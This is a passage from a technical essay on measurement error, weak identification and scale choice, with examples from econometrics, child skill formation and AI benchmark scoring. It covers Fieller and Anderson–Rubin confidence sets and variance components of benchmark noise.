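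*Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* (Dufour, 1997) extended the argument to every parameter that is "locally almost unidentified". Near some point in the model, such a parameter can take any value in a wide range while the distribution of the data barely changes. Examples include ratios of regression coefficients and slopes estimated with an instrument. At that point, a valid 95% set must be unbounded at least 95% of the time if the range is infinite, and as wide as the whole range at least 90% of the time if it is finite.

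Economists often exclude the problematic point by assumption, for example by requiring that the variance of p is greater than zero. Dufour shows that this doesn't solve the problem, because populations arbitrarily close to the excluded point remain.

The theorem also applies to the bootstrap. In its common form, an analyst draws many new samples from the original data, recalculates the slope in each, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Every recalculated slope is finite, so the interval is finite and its honest coverage is zero. Intervals based on refined standard error formulas are also finite and have zero honest coverage. All these methods approximate the distribution of the estimation error, but that distribution depends on parameters about which the data may contain little information.

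### Keeping every value that passes a test

Valid sets come from testing each candidate value separately and keeping the ones that pass. Let the ratio of interest be a/b, where an analyst has normally distributed, independent estimates of a and b with standard errors s_a and s_b. If the ratio equals r, then a − rb is zero. The statistician Edgar Fieller's method keeps r if the estimate of a − rb is within 1.96 of its standard errors from zero:

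|a − rb| ≤ 1.96 × √(s_a² + r² s_b²)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in r, and its solutions form the confidence set. At the true ratio, a − rb divided by its standard error has a standard normal distribution whatever a and b are, so coverage is exactly 95%. When the analyst estimates the standard errors from the same sample, a slightly larger number from the t distribution replaces 1.96. The usual interval follows from the same inequality if the estimated ratio replaces r under the square root. This makes the standard error too small when the true ratio is much larger than the estimate.

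With estimates a = 2 and b = 1, the results are:

| s_a | s_b | Usual 95% interval | Fieller 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.61 to 3.39 | 0.92 to 4.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.55 to 4.55 | below −11.2 or above 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −2.57 to 6.57 | every number |

In the first row, b is four standard errors from zero, and the Fieller set is an ordinary interval that extends further upward than downward. In the second row, b is only 1.67 standard errors from zero, so it could be slightly above or below zero. The ratio could then be very large in either direction, but it is unlikely to be near zero because a is clearly nonzero. An analyst who knows that the ratio is positive can conclude that it exceeds 0.71. In the third row, a and b could both be zero.

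Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain the two-piece set with a picture. The estimates are a point, with b on the horizontal axis and a on the vertical, and an ellipse around the point represents their uncertainty. The ratio is the slope of a line through the origin, and the confidence set consists of the slopes of all such lines that touch the ellipse. These lines form a wedge. If the wedge includes the vertical axis, its slopes rise to plus infinity and continue from minus infinity, so they form two pieces even though the wedge is in one piece. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line through the origin touches it, so the confidence set includes every possible ratio.

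Many researchers avoid Fieller sets because they look odd, but the alternative can be very bad. Suppose both standard errors are 1 and the true b is 0.0001, so the estimates are practically pure noise. Coverage then depends on the true ratio:

| True ratio | Usual 95% interval | Fieller 95% set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 95% |
| 10 | 31% | 95% |
| 100 | 9% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 95% |

Reporting the Fieller set only when it is finite can reduce the minimum coverage to zero. Tsao (1998), in *Conditional coverage probability of confidence intervals in errors-in-variables and related models*, proved this under some conditions, confirming a conjecture by Jerzy Neyman. The Fieller set is finite only when the estimate of b is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In the last row of the table, this happens by chance in 5% of samples, and those are almost exactly the samples in which the set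 misses the true ratio of 1,000. Nearly all of the 95% coverage therefore comes from the unbounded sets, and discarding them leaves intervals that are nearly always wrong. The same happens if a journal or company publishes only the finite intervals.

### The Anderson–Rubin test

The Anderson–Rubin test, which dates from around 1950, applies the same idea to a slope estimated with an instrument. In the income example the instrument was y₂, a second reading of income. To test a candidate slope β₀:

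1. Calculate c − β₀y for every family, where c is measured consumption and y is measured income.
2. Regress the result on y₂.
3. Keep β₀ if the coefficient on y₂ is not significantly different from zero.

If β₀ is the true slope, permanent income cancels out of c − β₀y, leaving only errors that a valid instrument does not predict. Dufour points out that with normal errors, the confidence set based on this fact has exact coverage no matter how weak the instrument is.

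Suppose there are 96 observations, the number of models with complete scores in Zhu's leaderboard snapshot, and the estimated slope is 0.9. If the instrument's correlation with measured income is 0.7, the Anderson–Rubin set is 0.75 to 1.10 and the usual interval is similar, at 0.73 to 1.07. If the correlation is only 0.15, the usual interval is 0.10 to 1.70, which suggests that the slope is positive, but the Anderson–Rubin set contains every number. It includes zero because the correlation between consumption and the instrument is only 0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

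With two or more instruments, the set can also be empty, if no single slope β₀ makes c − β₀y unrelated to all of them. A correct model gives an empty set at most 5% of the time, so Dufour treats an empty set as evidence against the model. A very short set is also somewhat suspect, because few slopes pass the test when the data nearly reject the model. When the regression has several slopes, an analyst can find the joint set for all of them and report the lowest and highest value of each. The resulting intervals are valid but usually wider than necessary.

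The test protects against weak instruments but not invalid ones. For example, if a second benchmark shares errors with the outcome, the confidence set will converge to the wrong slope.

### Known error variance

When there is no instrument but the analyst knows the variance of the measurement error, the slope is still a ratio:

β = Cov(c, y) / (Var(y) − Var(u))

*Asymptotically honest confidence sets for structural errors-in-variables models* (Huwang, 1996) treats this case, with true values drawn from a distribution. All earlier confidence sets for it had zero honest coverage (the lowest coverage over all parameter values) at every sample size. Huwang constructed sets whose honest coverage approaches at least the stated level as the sample grows. Gleser and Hwang's theorem implies that such sets must sometimes be unbounded.

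Whether this matters in practice depends mainly on reliability. With 96 observations and Var(y) = 1, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 0.15 if incomes are normal. If Var(u) is 0.3, the denominator is 0.7, nearly five standard errors from zero. If Var(u) is 0.8, the denominator is only 0.2, about 1.3 standard errors from zero, so it could well be zero. *Fiducial inference in the classical errors-in-variables model* (2017) likewise finds that existing intervals cover far too rarely when reliability is low and the sample is small. It proposes two new intervals that did better in simulations, and proves that one has correct coverage in large samples. If that interval is always finite, though, this is a weaker guarantee than honest coverage.

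Huwang's guarantee also requires the supplied error variance to be correct. Evaluators can estimate this variance by rerunning a benchmark, but reruns capture only the error that changes from run to run. Suppose the total error variance is 0.3, of which reruns capture only 0.03. The corrected slope is then 0.63 / 0.97 = 0.65, while the true slope is 0.9. With a large sample, even a set built by an honest method would be narrow and exclude the true slope.

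### Benchmarks with small loadings

The three-benchmark formula for the variance of capability, Var(θ) = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃, is a ratio too. If benchmark 3 is unrelated to θ, its loading λ₃ is zero, so c₁₃ and c₂₃ are both zero and the formula becomes 0/0. A small loading also makes the formula unreliable. With 96 models and λ₃ = 0.1 instead of the earlier 0.5, the true c₂₃ is 0.08 and the standard error of its estimate is about 0.05. The estimate of c₂₃ could easily be close to zero or negative, so the estimate of Var(θ) could be huge or negative, and a variance can't be negative.

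Cox (2022), in *Weak Identification in Low-Dimensional Factor Models with One or Two Factors*, shows how to get valid intervals in this situation. The covariances are always easy to estimate, so Cox rewrites the model in terms of them, leaving Var(θ) as the only parameter that may be weakly identified. A test then keeps a candidate value V of Var(θ) if c₁₂c₁₃ / V agrees with c₂₃ to within sampling error. Like Fieller's method, the test never divides by an estimate that could be zero.

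Cox simulated samples of 500 units with three indicators. The latent variable and all the errors had a variance of 1, and the first two loadings were 1. The test wrongly rejected a value that fitted the data 5.7% of the time, close to the intended 5%, but the intervals for Var(θ) became very wide as the third loading shrank:

| Loading of indicator 3 | Average length of the 95% interval for Var(θ) |
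|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 0.22 | 1.8 |
| 0.09 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 3.8 |

(The last figure is finite presumably because the simulations searched a limited range of variances.) How strongly the data identify Var(θ) depends on the product of the second and third loadings and on the sample size. When both loadings were 0.47, the average length was 1.5, almost twice as long as with loadings of 1 and 0.45. With 96 units instead of 500, the third loading would have to be about 1.0 to identify Var(θ) as strongly as 0.45 does in the table.

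Estimating the number of factors doesn't reveal the problem. With a second loading of 1, two standard selection criteria correctly chose one factor in every simulation, even when the third loading was zero. Cox recommends checking products of covariances instead.

Weak identification is probably not a serious concern for the dominant factor in AI benchmarks. The average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's snapshot would be impossible if most loadings were near zero. Weak identification is more of a concern for a second factor. Identifying two factors requires at least three benchmarks with nonzero loadings on each, and the two sets of loadings must not be proportional. If every benchmark that rewards coding skill also rewards general capability to nearly the same degree, estimates of the two may look precise, but valid intervals would show that the data barely distinguish them. Adding a benchmark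 that depends strongly on one skill and little on the other would help more than adding several that mix both.

Even with λ₃ = 0, benchmarks 1 and 2 confine Var(θ) to a range, which runs from 0.64 to 2 in the earlier example. Cox (2020), in *Weak Identification with Bounds in a Class of Minimum Distance Models*, uses such limits to construct valid intervals of finite length. Dufour's result for finite ranges now applies instead of his result for infinite ones, so near λ₃ = 0 a valid 95% interval must usually be about as wide as the whole range from 0.64 to 2. Cox found that standard robust tests either fail to exclude values outside the limits or reject true values near them too often.

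A small loading also affects the estimate for a single model. If one benchmark is the only evidence, the estimate of θ is the score minus the intercept, divided by the loading. Suppose a model scores one unit above a known intercept, the error variance is 0.25 and the estimated loading is 0.5. The estimate of θ is then 2. If the loading has a standard error of 0.1, the Fieller set for θ is 0.04 to 4.69, while the usual interval is −0.11 to 4.11. If the standard error is 0.3, the Fieller set is everything below −10.5 or above 0.04, so it has no upper limit. The time horizons that the evaluation organisation METR publishes for AI models are also calculated from a ratio of two estimated coefficients.

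### Assuming a minimum reliability

These impossibility results all depend on parameter values at which an indicator is almost pure noise. Assuming that the reliability ratio is at least 0.5 excludes those values, although assuming only that it is above zero does not. An ordinary regression estimates an attenuated slope, which is the true slope times the reliability ratio, and the usual 95% confidence interval is valid for that attenuated slope. If both ends of the interval are positive, the analyst can get an interval for the true slope by keeping the lower end and dividing the upper end by the minimum reliability. This interval is finite and has at least 95% coverage if the assumed minimum is correct and the errors are classical.

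In the income example the ordinary slope is 0.63, the true slope is 0.9 and the true reliability ratio is 0.7. With 96 observations, the ordinary interval is 0.52 to 0.74.

| Assumed minimum reliability | 95% interval, 96 observations | Range with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.63 to 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 to 1.05 | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 to 1.47 | 0.63 to 1.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 to 3.68 | 0.63 to 3.15 |

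Assuming too little makes the interval wide, but assuming too much is worse because the interval looks precise and misses the true value, as in the first row. This mistake may not be detectable from the data.

Frisch's bounds assume only that the errors are unrelated, and they give an upper limit of 1.06 here. That limit is Var(c) / Cov(c, y), and in a sample the covariance may be indistinguishable from zero, so estimating the limit brings back the original problem. Booth and Hall (1993), in *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Functional Relationships in Errors-in-Variables Models*, construct bands around the range of possible lines when the analyst knows only that the ratio of the two error variances lies in some interval. They report meaningful results even when that interval runs from zero to infinity. Such bands are useful when the two variables are clearly correlated, but the bootstrap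 cannot make them always finite and also keep their stated coverage in every case.

Pratt and Krasker (1986), in *Bounding the Effects of Proxy Variables on Regression Coefficients*, weaken a different assumption by allowing the errors in the score and the outcome to be related. They start from a minimum correlation between the proxy and the true variable and derive intervals for the true coefficients that hold whatever the other unobserved correlations are. They also ask how good a proxy must be to guarantee the sign of a coefficient. With a single explanatory variable, the proxy's squared correlations with the true variable and with the outcome must add up to more than 1. If time saved by programmers has a correlation of 0.6 with a benchmark score, the score's squared correlation with capability must exceed 0.64 to guarantee that capability and time saved rise together.

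For AI benchmarks, the minimum reliability is hard to justify. A high correlation between reruns gives only an upper limit on reliability, because reruns share some of their errors. The correlation between benchmarks from different teams is better evidence. If their errors are unrelated, the squared correlation is a lower limit on the reliability of each, so a correlation of 0.79 gives a limit of 0.62. Allowing for sampling error with 96 models lowers this limit to about 0.49. Errors shared between the benchmarks would raise the correlation and make even 0.49 too high.

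Another approach is to limit the size of the error directly. Suppose an evaluator can argue that all errors together have a standard deviation of at most 10 percentage points, which doesn't seem excessive given that Jo and Wilson found shifts of up to 15 points from rewording alone. If scores on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 20 points, classical errors within that limit imply a reliability of at least 1 − 100/400 = 0.75. Among the newest models, the standard deviation of scores might be only 12 points, which lowers the minimum reliability to 0.31. If it is 10 points or less, the argument gives no positive minimum. The same benchmark can therefore support a finite interval when the analysis includes old and new models, but may not when it includes only the most capable.

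## Children's skills: recovering a latent ability from several tests

In child development, the latent variable is both an explanatory variable and an outcome, whereas in the income example it only explained an outcome. A child's skill at age five helps to produce her skill at seven, and no test measures either exactly. Researchers also want to know how fast skill grows, which is hard to measure because the tests change as children get older. The same difficulty arises when tracking AI capability through a changing set of benchmarks.

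Cunha, Heckman and Schennach (2010), in *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, asked whether parents' investment in a child matters more early or late. They used data on 2,207 firstborn white children from a US survey, the Children of the NLSY79, which began assessing children every two years in 1986. The early stage of childhood ran to age five or six and the late stage to 13 or 14. The latent variables were the child's cognitive skill, the child's non-cognitive skill (social and emotional traits), parental investment, and the mother's own cognitive and non-cognitive skills. Each had several indicators, which depended on its logarithm:

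Z_j = μ_j + λ_j ln θ + ε_j

A second equation describes growth:

θ_next = [γ₁θ^φ + γ₂N^φ + γ₃I^φ + γ₄C^φ + γ₅M^φ]^(1/φ) × e^η

Here θ and N are the child's current cognitive and non-cognitive skills, I is investment, C and M are the mother's skills, and η is a random shock. The weights γ add up to 1. Economists call this equation a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The parameter φ sets the elasticity, which is 1/(1 − φ). When the elasticity is high, extra investment can easily make up for low skill. Non-cognitive skill has an equation of the same form with its own weights.

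### What the tests measured, and the main estimates

The reliability ratios varied widely. About 54% of the variance in the cognitive tests came from cognitive skill, but the share was 96% for a reading test at ages five to six and under 5% for a scale of motor and social development in the first year of life. Measures of investment were less reliable. The ratio for how often the mother read to the child was 48% in the first year and 9% at ages three to four.

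These ratios assume that errors on different tests are unrelated. At ages five to six, two reading tests and a mathematics test from the same battery had ratios of 96%, 94% and 31%, respectively. The reading tests may measure general cognitive skill that well, or the latent variable at that age may be closer to reading skill than to general cognitive skill.

To see how measurement error affects the estimates, Cunha and colleagues estimated the model again with only one indicator for each latent variable, and assumed that indicator had no error. The table gives the results for cognitive skill, with standard errors in brackets where they matter most.

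| | Corrected, early stage | Corrected, late stage | Uncorrected, early stage | Uncorrected, late stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on investment | 0.231 (0.024) | 0.020 (0.006) | 0.067 (0.090) | 0.167 (0.018) |
| Weight on current cognitive skill | 0.487 | 0.902 | 0.403 | 0.657 |
| Elasticity of substitution | 2.57 | 0.42 | 1.60 | 0.55 |

When the estimates are corrected for measurement error, investment matters mainly in the early stage, and a poor start is hard to make up for later. Without the correction, early investment has no detectable effect and late investment has a substantial one. Measurement error therefore shrinks some estimates and inflates others. In the late stage, it lowers the estimated weight on current skill from 0.902 to 0.657, and because the weights must add up to 1, the total weight on the other inputs rises by the same amount.

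The comparison probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the single indicators used for early investment were not the least error-prone ones, although the paper describes them that way. For the first year, the paper used the number of books the child had, which had a reliability ratio of 21%, while how often the child ate with both parents had a ratio of 51%.

The standard errors also leave out uncertainty about which model is right. The first model gives a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.28 for the early weight on investment. When Cunha and colleagues allowed for fixed, unobserved differences between families, the weight fell to 0.161, with an interval of about 0.13 to 0.19. When they let parents adjust their investment to changing circumstances, it rose to 0.26. All three models correct for measurement error and find that early investment affects cognitive skill more than later investment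 does, so that finding is more reliable than any of the estimated weights. But at most one model can be right about the weight, and an interval based on a wrong model can have very poor coverage. Some estimated weights were also exactly zero, the lowest value the model permits, where the normal approximation behind a standard error breaks down.

In simulations based on the second model, the best way to raise a cohort's total schooling was to invest most in disadvantaged children while they were young. In a model with only cognitive skill, it was better to invest more in children who already had an advantage. The choice of latent variable therefore mattered as much as the correction for measurement error.

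### Two tests with independent errors

These estimates assume that the logarithms of the latent variables are normally distributed. In principle, several tests can reveal the whole distribution without that assumption. The basic result is Kotlarski's lemma, named after the mathematician Ignacy Kotlarski. Suppose two tests measure the same skill in the same units:

W₁ = θ + ω₁

W₂ = θ + ω₂

If θ, ω₁ and ω₂ are independent of each other and the errors have mean zero, the joint distribution of the two scores determines the distribution of θ, subject to a technical condition. Variances and covariances alone are not enough. Suppose θ has variance 1 and each error has variance 0.5. Each test then has a variance of 1.5, and the covariance is 1, whether θ is normally distributed or the population is split equally between children at θ = −1 and children at θ = +1. But the average of W₁W₂³ is 4.5 in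 the normal population and 2.5 in the split one, so a large enough sample can distinguish them.

The lemma uses all such information at once through the characteristic function, which is the average of e^(iζX) for every number ζ and describes the distribution of X completely. Writing f for the characteristic function of θ and g for that of ω₂, the argument is:

1. The average of e^(iζW₂) is f(ζ)g(ζ), because θ and ω₂ are independent.
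2. The average of iW₁e^(iζW₂) is f′(ζ)g(ζ), because the error in the first test averages out.
3. Dividing the second by the first cancels g and leaves f′(ζ)/f(ζ), which is the slope of ln f(ζ).
4. Since f(0) = 1, adding up the slopes from zero gives f(ζ), and with it the distribution of θ.

Cunha and colleagues proved a version that needs less than full independence:

- The first test's error averages zero whatever the skill and the second test's error: E[ω₁ | θ, ω₂] = 0.
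- The second test's error is independent of skill: ω₂ ⊥ θ.
- The denominator in step 3 is never zero: E[e^(iζW₂)] ≠ 0 for every ζ. This is the technical condition, and a normal distribution satisfies it.

The first test's error can therefore vary more among some children than others, but the second's cannot.

The two tests must also be put in the same units, which requires knowing their relative loadings. Cunha and colleagues obtain these from covariances, as in the three-benchmark example, using the same child's result two years later as the third score. In practice, the method therefore needs two measurements at each age, and data from more than one age.

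Knowing the distribution of skill in a population still leaves each child's skill uncertain, for the reasons given earlier for AI models. Estimating the distribution this way also takes a lot of data. Cunha and colleagues said a fully general approach needed too much data for their sample of children, so they used normal distributions or mixtures of them. Zhu's leaderboard snapshot is far smaller than that sample. Allowing for non-normality changed Cunha and colleagues' estimates only slightly.

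### Three tests with non-classical errors

Benchmark percentages violate the second condition, because their sampling error depends on θ, and contamination adds errors that do not average zero. Hu and Schennach (2008), in *Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models*, proved that instruments can identify a wide class of models with such non-classical errors. Cunha and colleagues restate the result for three measurements, each of which may depend on θ in an unknown, curved way. Besides requiring bounded densities, it makes four assumptions:

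- **Independence given skill.** Among children with the same θ, the three scores are unrelated: p(z₁, z₂, z₃ | θ) = p(z₁ | θ) p(z₂ | θ) p(z₃ | θ).
- **Enough variation.** The distribution of Z₁ has to change sufficiently with Z₂, and that of θ with Z₁. Formally, if a bounded function h satisfies E[h(Z₁) | Z₂ = z] = 0 for every z, then h is zero, and the same holds for functions of θ given Z₁. This property is called completeness.
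- **A third score that distinguishes skill levels.** If θ ≠ θ′, then p(z₃ | θ) and p(z₃ | θ′) differ.
- **A known centre for one test.** Some measure of location of Z₁, such as its mean, median or mode, equals θ among children with skill θ. For the mean, this is E[Z₁ | θ] = θ.

A small case shows how this works. Suppose half of all children are strong and half are weak, but no one knows who is who. Strong children pass tests 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and weak children with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The analyst sees only these shares:

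| Result on tests 1 and 2 | Share of all children | Share who also passed test 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 0.400 | 0.264 |
| Passed only test 1 | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| Passed only test 2 | 0.100 | 0.046 |
| Failed both | 0.250 | 0.079 |

The analyst arranges each column as a two-by-two matrix, with test 1 in the rows and test 2 in the columns, and multiplies the second matrix by the inverse of the first. The result has eigenvalues 0.7 and 0.3, which are the two groups' pass rates on test 3. Its eigenvectors, each scaled so its entries add up to 1, are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), which are the groups' pass and fail rates on test 1. The analyst thus learns how accurate the tests are without observing any child's true group.

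The calculation does not show which group is the strong one, so the analyst has to assume that the strong group passes test 1 more often. When skill is continuous, Hu and Schennach instead use the condition on the centre to put the eigenfunctions, the continuous counterpart of the eigenvectors, in a unique order. The condition also fixes the scale of θ to that of test 1.

Only test 1 needs a known centre, so an evaluator could combine one benchmark carefully protected from contamination with two that exaggerate capability by unknown amounts. Using the median instead of the mean would allow some contamination in the protected benchmark, if the contamination affected fewer than half of the models at each level of capability and the clean scores were concentrated closely enough around θ.

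Independence is the harder assumption to meet because benchmarks can share errors. For example, one developer might train on leaked questions from two of them. Analysing each developer's models separately would help, but it would split an already small sample.

### Anchoring scores to an adult outcome

Both results take the scale of θ from a test, and that scale is arbitrary. As Cunha and colleagues observe, any increasing function of a test score is an equally valid test score. They therefore convert skill into units of something that matters in adult life, a method called anchoring. In the simplest case, the analyst estimates how an adult outcome Q depends on skill at the end of childhood:

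Q = ρ₀ + ρ₁ ln θ + error

The anchored skill is then ρ₀ + ρ₁ ln θ, the outcome that the skill predicts. If the outcome Q is annual earnings and ρ₁ is $4,000, a child one log unit ahead of another is predicted to earn $4,000 more a year. Cunha and colleagues mainly used years of schooling completed by age 19 as the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome such as finishing high school, the anchored skill is a probability.

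The scale for a skill depends on which outcome is used to anchor it, and Cunha and colleagues found that this choice affected their estimates. A skill that adds a lot to schooling may add little to earnings. For AI, a similar anchor would be the time a model saves programmers, although that also depends on the available tools and how people use them.

Cunha and colleagues take the relation between skill and outcome at the end of childhood and apply it to skill at every earlier age. This makes sense only if a unit of θ is the same amount of skill at age three as at age 13, so anchoring alone doesn't put different ages on a common scale.

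### Fixing the scale again at each age

Cunha and colleagues fix the unit of skill by setting the loading of one test to 1 at every age. Doing this at one age is harmless in some models, but repeating it at every age amounts to assuming that the chosen tests are equally sensitive to skill at all ages.

Once the unit of skill is fixed at the first age, the growth equation may already determine it at later ages. Because the equation's weights add up to 1, inputs that all equal 10 produce a next-period skill of 10, apart from the shock. Agostinelli and Wiswall study how restrictions on the tests help to identify such equations in *Estimating the Technology of Children's Skill Formation*. According to Freyberger's *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models* (2025), they showed that fixing the unit again can make the model wrong. They proposed either leaving the later loadings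 free or using a more flexible growth equation with tests whose relation to skill does not change with age.

The choice of unit at the first age can also make the effect of investment appear to change with age when it doesn't. In an example by Freyberger, a 1% increase in investment always raises skill by 0.5%, and the test score is 12 times the logarithm of skill plus error. The factor of 12 could come from recording a result in months instead of years. An analyst who sets the first loading to 1 and requires the weights to add up to 1 will estimate an effect of 0.92% in the first period, 0.65% in the second and 0.51% by the fifth. The units alone make early investment seem nearly twice as productive as late investment. The constant effect and the declining effect fit the data equally well, so a larger sample would not help.

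That example uses a simple log-linear equation. With the CES equation, Freyberger shows, setting the first loading to 1 is acceptable if the other loadings are free, because the equation's shape determines how the scales of skill and investment are related. Fixing the loadings of both to 1 at every age, a common practice, overrides what the data imply. The estimates then depend on the units of the original variables. (Learning a scale from the shape of an equation is risky too, since the equation is itself a guess.)

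Freyberger tested how much this matters using a study of Indian children by Attanasio, Meghir and Nix, who had concluded that investment raises cognitive skill much more at age five than at age eight. They measured investment by spending on books, standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1. When Freyberger expressed the same spending in hundreds of rupees, the estimated effect was larger at eight than at five, and negative at five. Multiplying the test scores by three, which also added no information about the children, made the estimated effects much smaller.

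The original study found that a cash transfer to families did more for cognition between ages five and eight than before age five. This result held under an estimator that leaves the identified scales free, when results were expressed in log skill, but the benefits differed more between rich and poor families than in the original estimates. Freyberger did not re-estimate the model of Cunha and colleagues, so we don't know how much their finding about early investment depends on units, but their growth equation also has the CES form.

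### A gap that depends on the scale

The rescalings so far have only changed the unit. If scores are meaningful only as a ranking, any rescaling that preserves the order is allowed, including one that stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. This makes comparisons of growth even less reliable.

Fryer and Levitt, in *The Black-White Test Score Gap Through Third Grade*, found that Black children in the United States fell a further 0.10 standard deviations behind other children per school year, on average. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, examined how such findings change when the scores are rescaled without changing their order. Plausible rescalings reversed the growth of the reading gap in the survey that Cunha and colleagues had used, and greatly reduced it in a second survey. In an earlier version of the paper, Bond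 and Lang concluded that all the growth through the end of first grade probably reflected scaling decisions.

A reversal is easy to construct. Suppose that all children in a group have the same score:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten, original score | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Third grade, original score | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| Kindergarten, rescaled | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Third grade, rescaled | 80 | 70 | 10 |

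The new scale changes 30 to 40 and 65 to 70 and leaves 20 and 80 unchanged. The four scores stay in the same order, but the gap now shrinks by half instead of growing by half. Group A is ahead on any scale that preserves order, including these two, because within each grade every child in group A outscores every child in group B.

When the groups' scores overlap, rescaling can even change which group has the higher average. Suppose two children in group A score 10 and 60, and two in group B both score 30. Group A is ahead by 35 to 30. If the rescaling changes 30 to 45 and leaves 10 and 60 the same, group B is ahead by 45 to 35. This cannot happen if one group scores at least as high as the other at every percentile, so comparing whole distributions is safer than comparing means.

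One reply to this criticism is that some scales are better justified than others. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2013), Bond and Lang replaced each score with the average number of years of education that pupils with that score in that grade eventually completed. This form of anchoring does not assume a common scale across grades. Measured this way, the Black-White gap still grew rapidly in the early school years, but measurement error was biasing it downward. After correcting for this with instrumental variables, they found a large gap that stayed roughly constant across grades. The apparent growth may have come from tests becoming less noisy in later grades. Noise pulls the predictions for all pupils toward the average, which narrows the measured gap, and Cunha and colleagues found that tests of younger children are generally noisier.

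Freyberger responds by reporting quantities that do not depend on the scale. A restriction counts as a normalisation for a quantity only if imposing it does not change the set of values that the data allow for that quantity. By this definition, setting a loading to 1 can be a normalisation for ranks but an assumption about growth rates. In the Indian data, moving a typical child from the 40th to the 60th percentile of investment at age five raises her from the 46th to the 51st percentile of skill at age eight. The data also identify effects in the units of a named test. Spending 783 rupees (one standard deviation) more on books corresponds to a 0.26 standard deviation increase in a vocabulary score.

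### Rankings, distances and growth in AI capability

Suppose three successive AI models score 50%, 75% and 92% on a benchmark without measurement error. The gains are 25 and 17 percentage points, so progress seems to be slowing. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, the gains are 1.10 and 1.34, so progress seems to be speeding up. The models' order is the same on both scales.

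If any order-preserving scale is allowed, the ratio of the second gain to the first could be any positive number. An honest confidence set for that ratio would have to include every positive number, however many questions the benchmark had. A short interval for the rate of progress therefore depends on a choice of scale, and its stated coverage applies only to growth measured on that scale. A later section on prices considers how much the spacing of a capability scale affects a regression.

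Rankings are more secure, but they can still be wrong. In the three-benchmark example from the first section, the standard error of one model's θ was 0.51. If two models' capabilities differ by 0.5, independent errors of that size will put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. A confidence set for a model's rank should allow for these errors and for any that favour one developer's models.

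Ranks within each age group do not show whether eight-year-olds are more skilled than five-year-olds, and Freyberger notes that scores alone do not show whether children got smarter or the tests got easier. The same problem arises when comparing AI models released years apart, but evaluators can often run the old and new models on the same questions under the same conditions. If developers have withdrawn the old model, or if it scores near zero on every benchmark that still challenges the new one, evaluators have to compare the two through intermediate models and assume that each benchmark measures the same capability in every model.

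## One benchmark score: noise from items, prompts, runs and judges

A model's benchmark score depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the model. Evaluators pick a set of questions or tasks (the items), word the instructions (the prompt), run the model once or several times, and often have another language model (the judge) grade the answers. Other choices would have produced a different score, but the usual 95% interval accounts only for the choice of items and for whatever else varies from item to item.

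Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls the combined effect of these sources of noise "total evaluation error" and measures it on several benchmarks. The method comes from generalizability theory, which educational researchers use to estimate how much of the variation in exam marks comes from the pupils, the questions and the examiners.

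### Variance components

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on N items with V prompts, M judges and R runs of every combination. Leaving out the other interactions, which behave in the same way, the variance of the average score is:

Var(average) = σ²_item / N + σ²_prompt / V + σ²_judge / M + σ²_item×judge / (NM) + σ²_run / (NVMR)

Each σ² is a variance component. The judge component is large if some judges are more lenient than others. The item-by-judge component is large if judges disagree about which answers are acceptable, even if they all pass the same number. Averaging over a factor reduces the noise from that factor and from every interaction that includes it, but not from other components, so even a thousand extra items would not reduce the noise from the judge component.

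If a score lies between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across items and 0.03 across prompts, then testing 1,000 items with a single prompt gives an ordinary standard error of 0.4/√1000 = 0.013. This leaves out the variation between prompts. When that is included, the score's standard deviation around the mean for all prompts is √(0.4²/1000 + 0.03²) = 0.033.

| Items | Ordinary 95% margin | Actual standard deviation | Coverage of the all-prompts mean |
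|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.078 | 0.050 | 88% |
| 1,000 | ±0.025 | 0.033 | 55% |
| 10,000 | ±0.008 | 0.030 | 20% |

Adding items narrows the interval around the model's score with this one prompt, which is not the quantity we want to estimate. Running 1,000 items with each of five prompts takes half as many answers as running 10,000 items with one prompt, and lowers the standard deviation to 0.018.

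The correction requires the prompt standard deviation, which cannot be estimated from one prompt. Jo and Wilson prove a similar result for the wording of a benchmark's questions, where adding a constant to the model's true accuracy and subtracting it from the wording effect leaves the data unchanged. An evaluator with one prompt must therefore get a limit on the prompt effect from another source or report an interval that covers most of the scale.

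A few prompts or judges give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation of their effects on the score. If those effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five prompts, and from 0.5 to 6.3 times with three judges. When either prompts or judges dominate the error, the usual multiplier of 1.96 in the score's 95% interval should rise to 2.78 for a sample of five and 4.30 for a sample of three. These calculations treat the prompts and judges as random draws from some population, but evaluators nearly always pick them by hand.

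### Items and runs

Whether the item component belongs in the interval depends on the target. It belongs there for generalized accuracy but not for benchmark accuracy, because the latter concerns only the questions in the test. Suppose a model averages 70% on 200 questions. The variance of a single answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Say that 0.14 of this comes from differences between questions and 0.07 from the model's inconsistency on the same question. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

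| Target | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Generalized accuracy | 3.2 | 2.7 |

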